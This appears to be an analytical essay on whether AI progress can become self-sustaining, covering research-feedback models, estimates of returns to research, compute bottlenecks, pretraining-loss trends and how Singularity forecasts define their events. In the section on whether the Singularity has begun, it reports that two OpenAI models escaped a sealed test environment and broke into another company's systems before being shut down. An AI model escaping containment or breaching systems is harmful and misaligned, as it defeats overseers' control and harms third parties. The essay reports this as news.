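Some series, such as real interest rates, should react sooner than GDP because they depend partly on expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. If investors foresaw explosive growth, rates should therefore rise before it arrived. Rates have risen enough for a "mild" rating on the tracker, but a rush to finance data centres would also raise them, even if all the data centres ended up losing money.

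Payroll data are also quick, and they bear on the first of Nordhaus's tests, which nobody can measure well for the whole economy. The Stanford lab follows employment at 25,000 US firms. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The number of young home health aides, whose work AI hardly touches, has also grown. Across workers of all ages the gap is much smaller, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least. Employment of young people has tended to fall or grow more slowly in occupations where users hand whole tasks over to AI, and shows no clear pattern where they work alongside it, as one would expect if AI were replacing labour in the first group. But the cause is still in dispute. Humlum and Vestergaard,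 whose work the lab cites, found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it did not depend on whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

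## Can an intelligence explosion be measured inside AI research?

An intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies and show up in economic growth figures late or never, so the best place to look for one is the companies' own research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that machines able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an explosion, although Good thought they "unquestionably" would. Ideas tend to become harder to find, and if they do so quickly enough, progress will keep slowing even with superb machine researchers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends largely on a number that economists already estimate for ordinary industries.

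### Good's argument as an equation

Call algorithmic efficiency A, so that when A doubles, developers need half as much compute to train an equally good model. Call research effort R. In a model that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, the growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = c R^λ A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much faster research goes when more of it happens at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, while a lower value means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find, and c only sets the unit of time. As long as people do the research, A can keep growing at a steady rate only if R keeps rising. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

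Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and suppose that each doubling of A lets those chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and with a new constant c the equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = c A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, with k = λ − β in the notation used for population. In the long run, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Chalmers's proportionality thesis thus becomes a claim about the size of r.

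Each doubling of A divides the next doubling time by 2^(λ−β). With λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, this gives:

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | Never completed |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Never completed |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | About 9 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | About 3.4 years |

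Explosive growth in this sense need not be fast. With r = 1.2, research takes about eight years to reach ten times its starting pace, by which time efficiency has risen a millionfold. With r = 2, reaching that pace takes about three years and requires only a hundredfold rise in efficiency.

The starting speed matters as much as r. If automation cut the first doubling from twelve months to one, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about two years even with r = 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last. The "explosive" case, with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of twelve months, would need more than six years for the same gain. The risk of sudden change therefore depends on the size of the initial jump as well as on whether the loop sustains itself.

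### Software, chips and factories

AI could also improve the chips it runs on. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software, and the main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and factories then need many months to adopt a new design and produce a stock of chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, which takes years.

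Forethought expects AI companies to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and the companies can collect all the training data they need from their own staff. Chip designers, by contrast, often pass their skills from master to apprentice, and they have to test their designs in the physical world. Earlier feedback loops keep running when later ones start, so three kinds of explosion are plausible.

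| Type of explosion | Work that AI has taken over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Months | About 50% | 12 |
| AI technology | AI research and chip design | Many months | About 75% | 18 |
| Full stack | All of the above, plus building and running chip factories | Years | About 90% | 23, using energy captured on Earth |

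The percentages assume that AI has already taken over the work in the second column and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes, so they are not the overall chances of an explosion. "Room to grow" is how far effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it) could rise before reaching physical limits. Forethought also caps the speed of progress at about a hundred times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. If only software improves, progress would reach that cap after effective compute had grown by four powers of ten if r = 2, but only after all twelve if r = 1.2.

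The surest type of explosion is thus also the slowest to start. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that neither software nor chip design will be enough, and that a full-stack explosion will begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and become extremely fast only much later. It also considers it plausible that a rapid software explosion will fade after about three orders of magnitude and the hardware loops will then take over. An observer would then see a sudden burst, a pause and a second acceleration, and might conclude during the pause that the Singularity was not going to happen.

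*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition on r to a whole economy. Better chips help software research, better software helps chip design, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues express the feedbacks mathematically as a table. Each entry is the percentage by which the yearly gain in one quantity, such as software efficiency or the stock of chips, rises when another quantity grows by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedbacks, exceeds 1.

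An r below 1 for software would not rule out an intelligence explosion, because software and chip design can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose each has a feedback of 0.7 on itself, which is too weak to sustain acceleration, and a feedback of 0.4 on the other. If they grow in step, the yearly gain in each is proportional to its size raised to the power 1.1, so both accelerate.

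Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. It produces a singularity within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't change this result if tasks are automated fast enough. The six-year figure calls for the same caution as the dates derived from population curves.

### How large is r?

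Historical growth rates provide an estimate of r. While efficiency grows at a steady rate, the benefit of extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year. The staff of leading AI companies and the compute they use for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, which gives r = 1, on the boundary.

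The efficiency estimate is one of many in the same review, which range from 1.5 times a year for pretraining at small scale to ten times a year for the whole process of making a model. With the same tripling of effort, r would be 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. Forethought quotes a central estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take nearly three years at the bottom of Forethought's range. At the top, the entire infinite series of doublings would take two and a half years. We therefore can't tell from current estimates of r whether progress would speed up or slow down.

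The estimate of 1.2 comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also give a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, a software explosion will produce more than three years' worth of progress at the current rate in one year. This is higher than Forethought's 50% chance that software progress would accelerate at all, but the two estimates are compatible because automation gives research an initial boost whether or not r is above 1.

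So far the calculation has assumed that doubling A doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that someone could measure. Progress in AI becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it can speed up without any more people or compute, when

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to efficiency) > 1

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) is associated with a rise of around 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute and r is 1, each extra point must make research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive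 for progress to sustain itself.

The actual figure seems to be lower, at 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point. A year in which efficiency triples adds about seven points, which would have to triple the research effort, but at 9% each they don't quite double it.

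Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, which is probably right, because the engineers' figure is on the high side. People tend to overrate such gains, and technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Speeding up engineers also speeds up research by a smaller amount. But the conclusion depends on r being about 1. At 9% a point, an r of 1.8 would be enough to make progress self-sustaining, and that is well within the range that Davidson and Houlden allow. The 9% is also an average over all 16 points, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earliest.

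This approach has one advantage over Chalmers's argument because its result doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If Epoch AI doubled the size of every point, the same rise in compute would add half as many points, but each point would have twice the effect on research, so the product would be the same.

### Do AI researchers run out of experiments?

The most important objection to a software explosion is that testing ideas takes compute. Even if an AI company could run a million copies of an excellent researcher, they would all have to share the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments and similar work.

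Suppose research effort is L^θ E^(1−θ), where L is the work of AI researchers, E is compute for experiments, and θ is the weight of labour. If E is fixed, doubling L multiplies effort by only 2^θ, so the condition for an intelligence explosion changes from r > 1 to r > 1/θ. This means r must exceed 2 if labour and experiments have equal weight, and 3 if labour has a weight of one third. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, the weight of labour shrinks as AI researchers multiply, and the loop eventually slows down whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu have tried to estimate this elasticity for AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

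The objection has a strong and a moderate form. On the strong view, extra researchers barely help unless compute grows faster too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers recent evidence from Anthropic, where progress became roughly twice as fast although training compute did not grow any faster. This counts against the strong view. On the moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, compute would cap progress only at several times the present pace, so the Anthropic evidence does not test it.

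Some improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a company with fixed compute could neither find them nor use them. If all improvements were like that, much better algorithms would help little until the company bought more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the software loop, but probably not by much. Measurements of software progress can wrongly include gains that come from larger training runs, but Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for runs to grow between measurements. The argument is reasonable if that guess is right, but only the companies can confirm it.

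Progress could be limited by steps that AI can't improve, as well as by a shortage of compute. Suppose that training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would only become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others. They also think AI could get much better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including algorithm design and much of mathematics, without improving nearly as quickly at messier work.

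If compute is scarce, part of an AI researcher's value lies in wasting less of it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this directly with eight open-ended research problems. The AI model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries out the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a standard AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. A model that matches that attempt's score with half the compute gets a multiplier of 2.

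The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If the recent pace continued for a year, researchers could get 16 times as much out of the same chips, which would answer much of the compute objection.

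When Sherburn compares the models by their final scores instead, the acceleration disappears, and performance has kept doubling every 14.6 months. This is probably because scores rise quickly at the start of a run and slowly at the end. A model that is slightly better overall can pass the expert's final score much earlier, so a modest gain in quality looks like a large reduction in compute. Both measurements are correct, but which one matters depends on whether real research is more like reaching a known target sooner or getting further than anyone has before.

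TasteVal shows that one input to the loop has improved, one that people often describe as a human speciality. It does not show that progress in AI as a whole is faster or self-sustaining. It also leaves out the choice of problem, where models seem weaker. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

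### What does the fall in pretraining loss mean?

In late November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that most methods in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.

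OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the right piece of text rose from 37% at a loss of 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

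In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times faster. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The change is more striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute lowers loss by less than the previous one.

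But the factor of seven depends partly on how slow progress was beforehand. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated, mostly human research all at once. Loss fell by 0.23, from 0.99 to 0.76, in about four years. If we treat the stall and the recovery as a single period, the recent rate is less than three times the average, which is still fast but much less mysterious. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggests that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of test data, and it may not have corrected for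 a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

Loss also misses much of what makes current models capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). So AI kept improving during the flat years in OpenAI's record, and some of the apparent acceleration in 2026 may just be progress moving back from reinforcement learning to pretraining.

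OpenAI's record therefore shows faster progress in pretraining at one company. It doesn't show that the progress was self-sustaining, because OpenAI did not hold its compute or staff constant, and the curve would look the same whether people or machines had found the improvements. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, and according to Lorica, he expects AI to contribute to them. That would be the software loop at work, but recognising it would require knowing whether people or AI had made the advances.

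### Capability scores and the view from inside Anthropic

The ECI covers the whole of training, so it avoids the main weakness of pretraining loss. On Epoch AI's list, the leading score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. The margins of error are two or three points, about what the leading score gains in a typical quarter, so it takes most of a year to confirm a change of pace. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

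This is evidence of faster progress, but a new training method is enough to explain it, and the speed-up came before AI was doing much of the research. A single invention can speed up progress once without making the next invention come sooner.

Evidence that AI itself is speeding up AI research comes mainly from one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to Anthropic's staff and data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the difference, and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of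 this because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if this acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends mostly on whether it does compound. When AI takes over work from people, research gets a one-time boost, which can double the pace even if r is well below 1. In the fully automated model with r = 1.2, the pace doubles only after efficiency has risen 64-fold, which takes more than four years if the first doubling takes 12 months. A doubling of the pace within about a year is far too fast to fit that model. Either r is much higher than most people think, or, more likely, Anthropic is in the middle of the handover from human to AI labour.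 The handover could make progress very fast for the next few years, but it will end, and what happens after that depends on r.

Davidson breaks the loop into three links and asks what the METR report adds to each. The link from more capable AI to more research labour looks much stronger than before. The link from labour to total research effort looks only slightly stronger, since compute could still become a bottleneck later. The link from effort to more capable AI also looks a bit stronger, since some of the recent speed-up seems to have happened because progress was easier than expected. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way". That seems right, because the report provides good evidence of faster progress but only weak evidence that this progress is self-sustaining.

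In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is a sign of how useful AI has become to its researchers, but it also means that research effort has been growing much faster than the usual estimates assume. If progress has sped up by less than effort has, r is lower than it looked.

AI companies could settle much of this with their own data and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The cleanest test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress to see how far labour and compute can replace each other. Since that would be expensive,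 a company could begin by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

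## Do forecasts of the Singularity all predict the same event?

Thousands of people have forecast when the Singularity will arrive, though researchers can't yet tell whether AI progress will sustain itself. Judging a forecast true or false requires resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as the event. These criteria vary so much that two people with the same expectations can give dates decades apart, yet journalists often quote the dates as if they all referred to the same event.

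A forecast without such rules can hardly be wrong. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual survey that ends with predictions for the next twelve months. The last of the nine predictions is "AGI 2027", with no conditions to meet. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) points out that Benaich gives no definition of AGI, although he grades himself more strictly than most forecasters do. Benaich counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

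### One name, many dates

Metaculus, an online platform that pools its users' forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), defines a "weakly general" system by four tests, including the mathematics section of the SAT (a US school exam) and the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question requires a single unified system to pass four tests. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold betting market with the same criteria, these include a two-hour Turing test, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose the system as a machine, and a test of general robotic ability.

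Metaculus also has questions about transformative AI, which Cotra defined as software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. During that revolution, world economic growth rose from about 0.1% to about 1% a year. Another tenfold rise would take today's growth of about 3% to about 30%, so some questions set the threshold at annual growth of 25% or 30%. *When will we have transformative AI?* (Aldred and Barnett, 2023) instead asks about transformative AI by name.

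The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) set its threshold for growth in world output at 15%. Output in some year has to exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the answers of 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Both groups also forecast the arrival of "advanced AI", defined as a system that passes a two-hour Turing test, answers questions from many fields, solves programming problems and learns Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play.

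The organisers of the tournament now run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must agree that such a system exists.

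| Question | What has to happen | Median forecast | When forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI, Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including a school exam and a video game | September 2027 | Second half of 2026 |
| AGI, Metaculus | One system passes four harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 | Second half of 2026 |
| Transformative AI, Metaculus | AI has an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution | May 2040 | February 2026 |
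| AGI, LEAP | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals at nearly all desk work | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Advanced AI, XPT | One system passes four tests, including a video game | Experts 2046, superforecasters 2060 | October 2022 |
| 30% growth, Metaculus | World output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | October 2059 | February 2026 |
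| 15% growth, XPT | World output exceeds 115% of its earlier peak | Chance by 2100: experts 19%, superforecasters 2.75% | October 2022 |

Some of this spread comes from who made the forecasts and when. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are outdated. It is still the best evidence that wording matters, because much the same people answered several questions within a few months. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AI that can fully substitute for human labour by 2070, and a 3.8% chance of 15% growth by then. Quoting just one of these figures as "the superforecasters' view of AGI" could make them look fairly bold or dismissive, depending on the figure chosen.

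Some of the same survey answers also contradict each other. Experts gave a 16% chance of 15% growth by 2070 but only a 10% chance by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Small differences between the answers to different questions may therefore be meaningless.

Metaculus forecasts have similar problems. Forecasters there expect superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, or about January 2030, which is ten months before they expect AGI. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added together, but the order is odd enough to suggest that they are picturing different things. Between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a copy stored by Longterm Wiki, the date for transformative AI moved from 2044 to 2040, while the date for 30% growth moved from 2055 to 2059. Whether forecasters seemed to be growing more optimistic about AI therefore depended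 on which question a reader followed.

Forecasts can differ even when their criteria are identical. In April 2026, the dates forecast on Manifold for the harder AGI question averaged 2036. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February, forecasters on Metaculus had given even odds by 2033. One likely reason for the gap is that Manifold displays an average, which a few very late dates can pull upwards, while Metaculus displays a median. Following one question on one site is the best way to track changes of opinion. On Metaculus, the AGI date moved from June 2033 in October 2025 to November 2030 within a year. The weak AGI date moved from October 2027 to June 2028, then back to September 2027.

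### Exact criteria that miss the point

Weak AGI is the clearest example of a question that is easy to judge but no longer measures what people care about. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recounts that an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in the autumn of 2026. That was about a year before Metaculus forecasters expected the first "weakly general" system. The question's four tests made sense as proxies in 2020 because a person who does well in an exam and learns a difficult game can usually do many other things. But AI systems' abilities are much more uneven. They can fail an easy test long after passing much harder ones, and they could pass all four tests and still be unable to hold down a job.

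The harder Metaculus question is too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. 80,000 Hours calls its definition "not great". Because it includes robotics, it may exclude an AI that could do every office job and most scientific research. But a system could qualify without being able to carry out long independent projects or come up with new scientific ideas. In April 2026, a small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the criteria are too weak. How that market resolves depends on whether its creator personally feels comfortable calling the first system to meet the criteria AGI.

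Growth thresholds have a different weakness. If the world economy grew 10% a year, it would double roughly every seven years, which would be unprecedented, but it would never meet the XPT criterion. Official statistics would at least settle whether growth had passed the threshold, even if they arrive late.

### Criteria that nobody can judge

Some forecasts use a criterion that fits the original idea of the Singularity but is hard to check. *How many years until the singularity?*, a market on Manifold, resolves when a recursively self-improving AI "outpowers the combined might of human civilization", though its creator promises only to try to close it. This criterion is much closer to what Good and Vinge had in mind than a test based on an exam and a video game. But nobody has measured the combined might of civilisation, and it is hard to see how anyone could compare it with an AI's power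 without an open conflict.

One commenter described an immensely powerful but passive AI whose operators keep control of its goals and its access to the outside world. The commenter thought this "superhuman pet" would not be a singularity, whereas a powerful AI free of human control would be one even if it were benevolent. Careful judges would disagree about this case, and two traders who agree about everything that will happen could still bet on opposite sides, because it is unclear whether "outpowers" means exercising power or only possessing it.

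### Bundles, judges and milestones

Question writers often combine several tests so that a narrow system can't qualify by excelling at one. The date then depends on when the last test is passed. If each of four tests has an 80% chance of being passed by a given year, and the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is only 41%. Real tests are not independent, since a better system tends to do better at everything, but the date still depends heavily on the test least like the others. For example, slow progress in robotics could delay "AGI" for years, and the delay would be weak evidence about how well AI can do research or office work.

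Another remedy is to let a person judge whether AGI has arrived. One XPT question was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. A knowledgeable judge can recognise a system that meets the spirit of the definition in a way nobody anticipated. But forecasters then have to predict the judge's opinion as well as the technology, and Bostrom, who was born in 1973, will probably not be alive in 2100.

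Using a panel such as LEAP's makes a forecast less dependent on one person. But readers easily overlook that the panellists forecast what most of the panel will say. Expecting 20% of a panel to choose an answer is different from giving that answer a 20% chance of being right. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of an error over this kind of framing, which the writer titotal explained in a detailed post.

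LEAP's headline date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. On that condition, experts give a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the condition, someone who held exactly these views would reach 50% at about 2057, seven years after the headline date.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts a series of milestones rather than a single event. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. In November 2026, all the forecasters thought the first milestone would probably arrive in 2027, and their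 estimates of the chance that the second would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Forecasters can spot their mistakes early by checking milestones. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason the forecasts changed. LEAP's shorter-range questions give equally quick feedback. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

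The drawback of a series of milestones is that it leaves open which one is the Singularity. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may be timing, including a particular capability, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. These could be months or years apart. Some milestones are also hard to judge. The first AI Futures milestone depends on whether a company would rather have AI researchers alone or the world's best people without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so nobody will observe the preference directly. I would still choose a series over a single date, because people can dispute one milestone and still use the others.

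### Has it already begun?

In late July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been saying much the same since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Altman said this days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

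In *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, Mullick (2026) interprets Altman's "singularity" as a feedback loop in which people use AI to write software, do research and improve the next AI. This fits Altman's 2025 description of researchers' use of AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025). Others tested Altman's claim against different definitions and reached different conclusions.

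| What "the Singularity" means | Who applied it | Verdict in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people build better AI, and progress speeds up | Altman, as Mullick reads him | Yes |
| AI produces better results than people can | Yaniv Romano, Technion | Possibly |
| AI exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself | University of Sydney | No |
| AI transforms civilisation in ways people can't control or predict | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | No |
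| AI escapes control, sets its own goals and can sustain itself | Jackson, an expert quoted by Fortune | No |

Romano's reason in The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) was that AI can solve mathematical problems that people can't. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answers no because AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave his definition in Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*. Jackson told Fortune (2026) that the escaped models had crossed a boundary but were still pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

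These verdicts hardly conflict on the facts. Altman could accept that people still choose the research goals, and his critics could accept that AI speeds up research. Bostrom's more careful answer, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, hardly conflicts with them either. He sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The psychologist Gary Marcus says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that we are not there "no matter how you slice it", which goes too far because we are there on Altman's apparent definition.

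That definition is too weak to be very useful, though. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so counting a feedback loop that includes people would put the start of the Singularity well before modern AI. Romano's version has a similar problem unless it specifies how many fields AI must lead in, since chess programs have produced better results than people since the 1990s. The claim is interesting only if the loop can run with little human help, and by that definition it was false in July.

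Bostrom also offers a comparison that supports Altman. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the event horizon, the boundary of no return, without noticing anything unusual. So ordinary daily life is only weak evidence that the Singularity hasn't begun, though it isn't evidence that it has. A definition under which nobody could tell whether it had begun has the same fault as the Manifold market.

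*SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports a rarer kind of disagreement. Two South African experts agreed on the test for Altman's claim but disagreed on whether it passed. To resolve this, they would have to compare what they believe about current systems, or how much evidence they think is enough to pass, rather than refine their definitions.

### Where Patel and Erdil really disagree

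In November 2026, two well-informed people gave dates that seem ten years apart. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation.

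Some of that gap comes from different definitions. Automating all the work could take longer than matching the best experts, because of robots, regulations or tasks that nobody has got round to automating. Erdil has used a strict definition before. In an April 2025 conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast about AI that could replace remote workers, Tamay Besiroglu said the date depended on whether the AI had to do everything or only most things, and Erdil meant "literally everything".

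A question worded nearly the same way for both sides gives a better comparison. Erdil gives about a 20% chance (10–20% in his own words) that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts the chance above 50%. Patel's forecast is for 2030, so it could still come true if nothing happened before 2029, but it clearly implies a higher chance than Erdil's. This is a real disagreement about what will happen, but a much smaller one than a ten-year gap suggests. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge.

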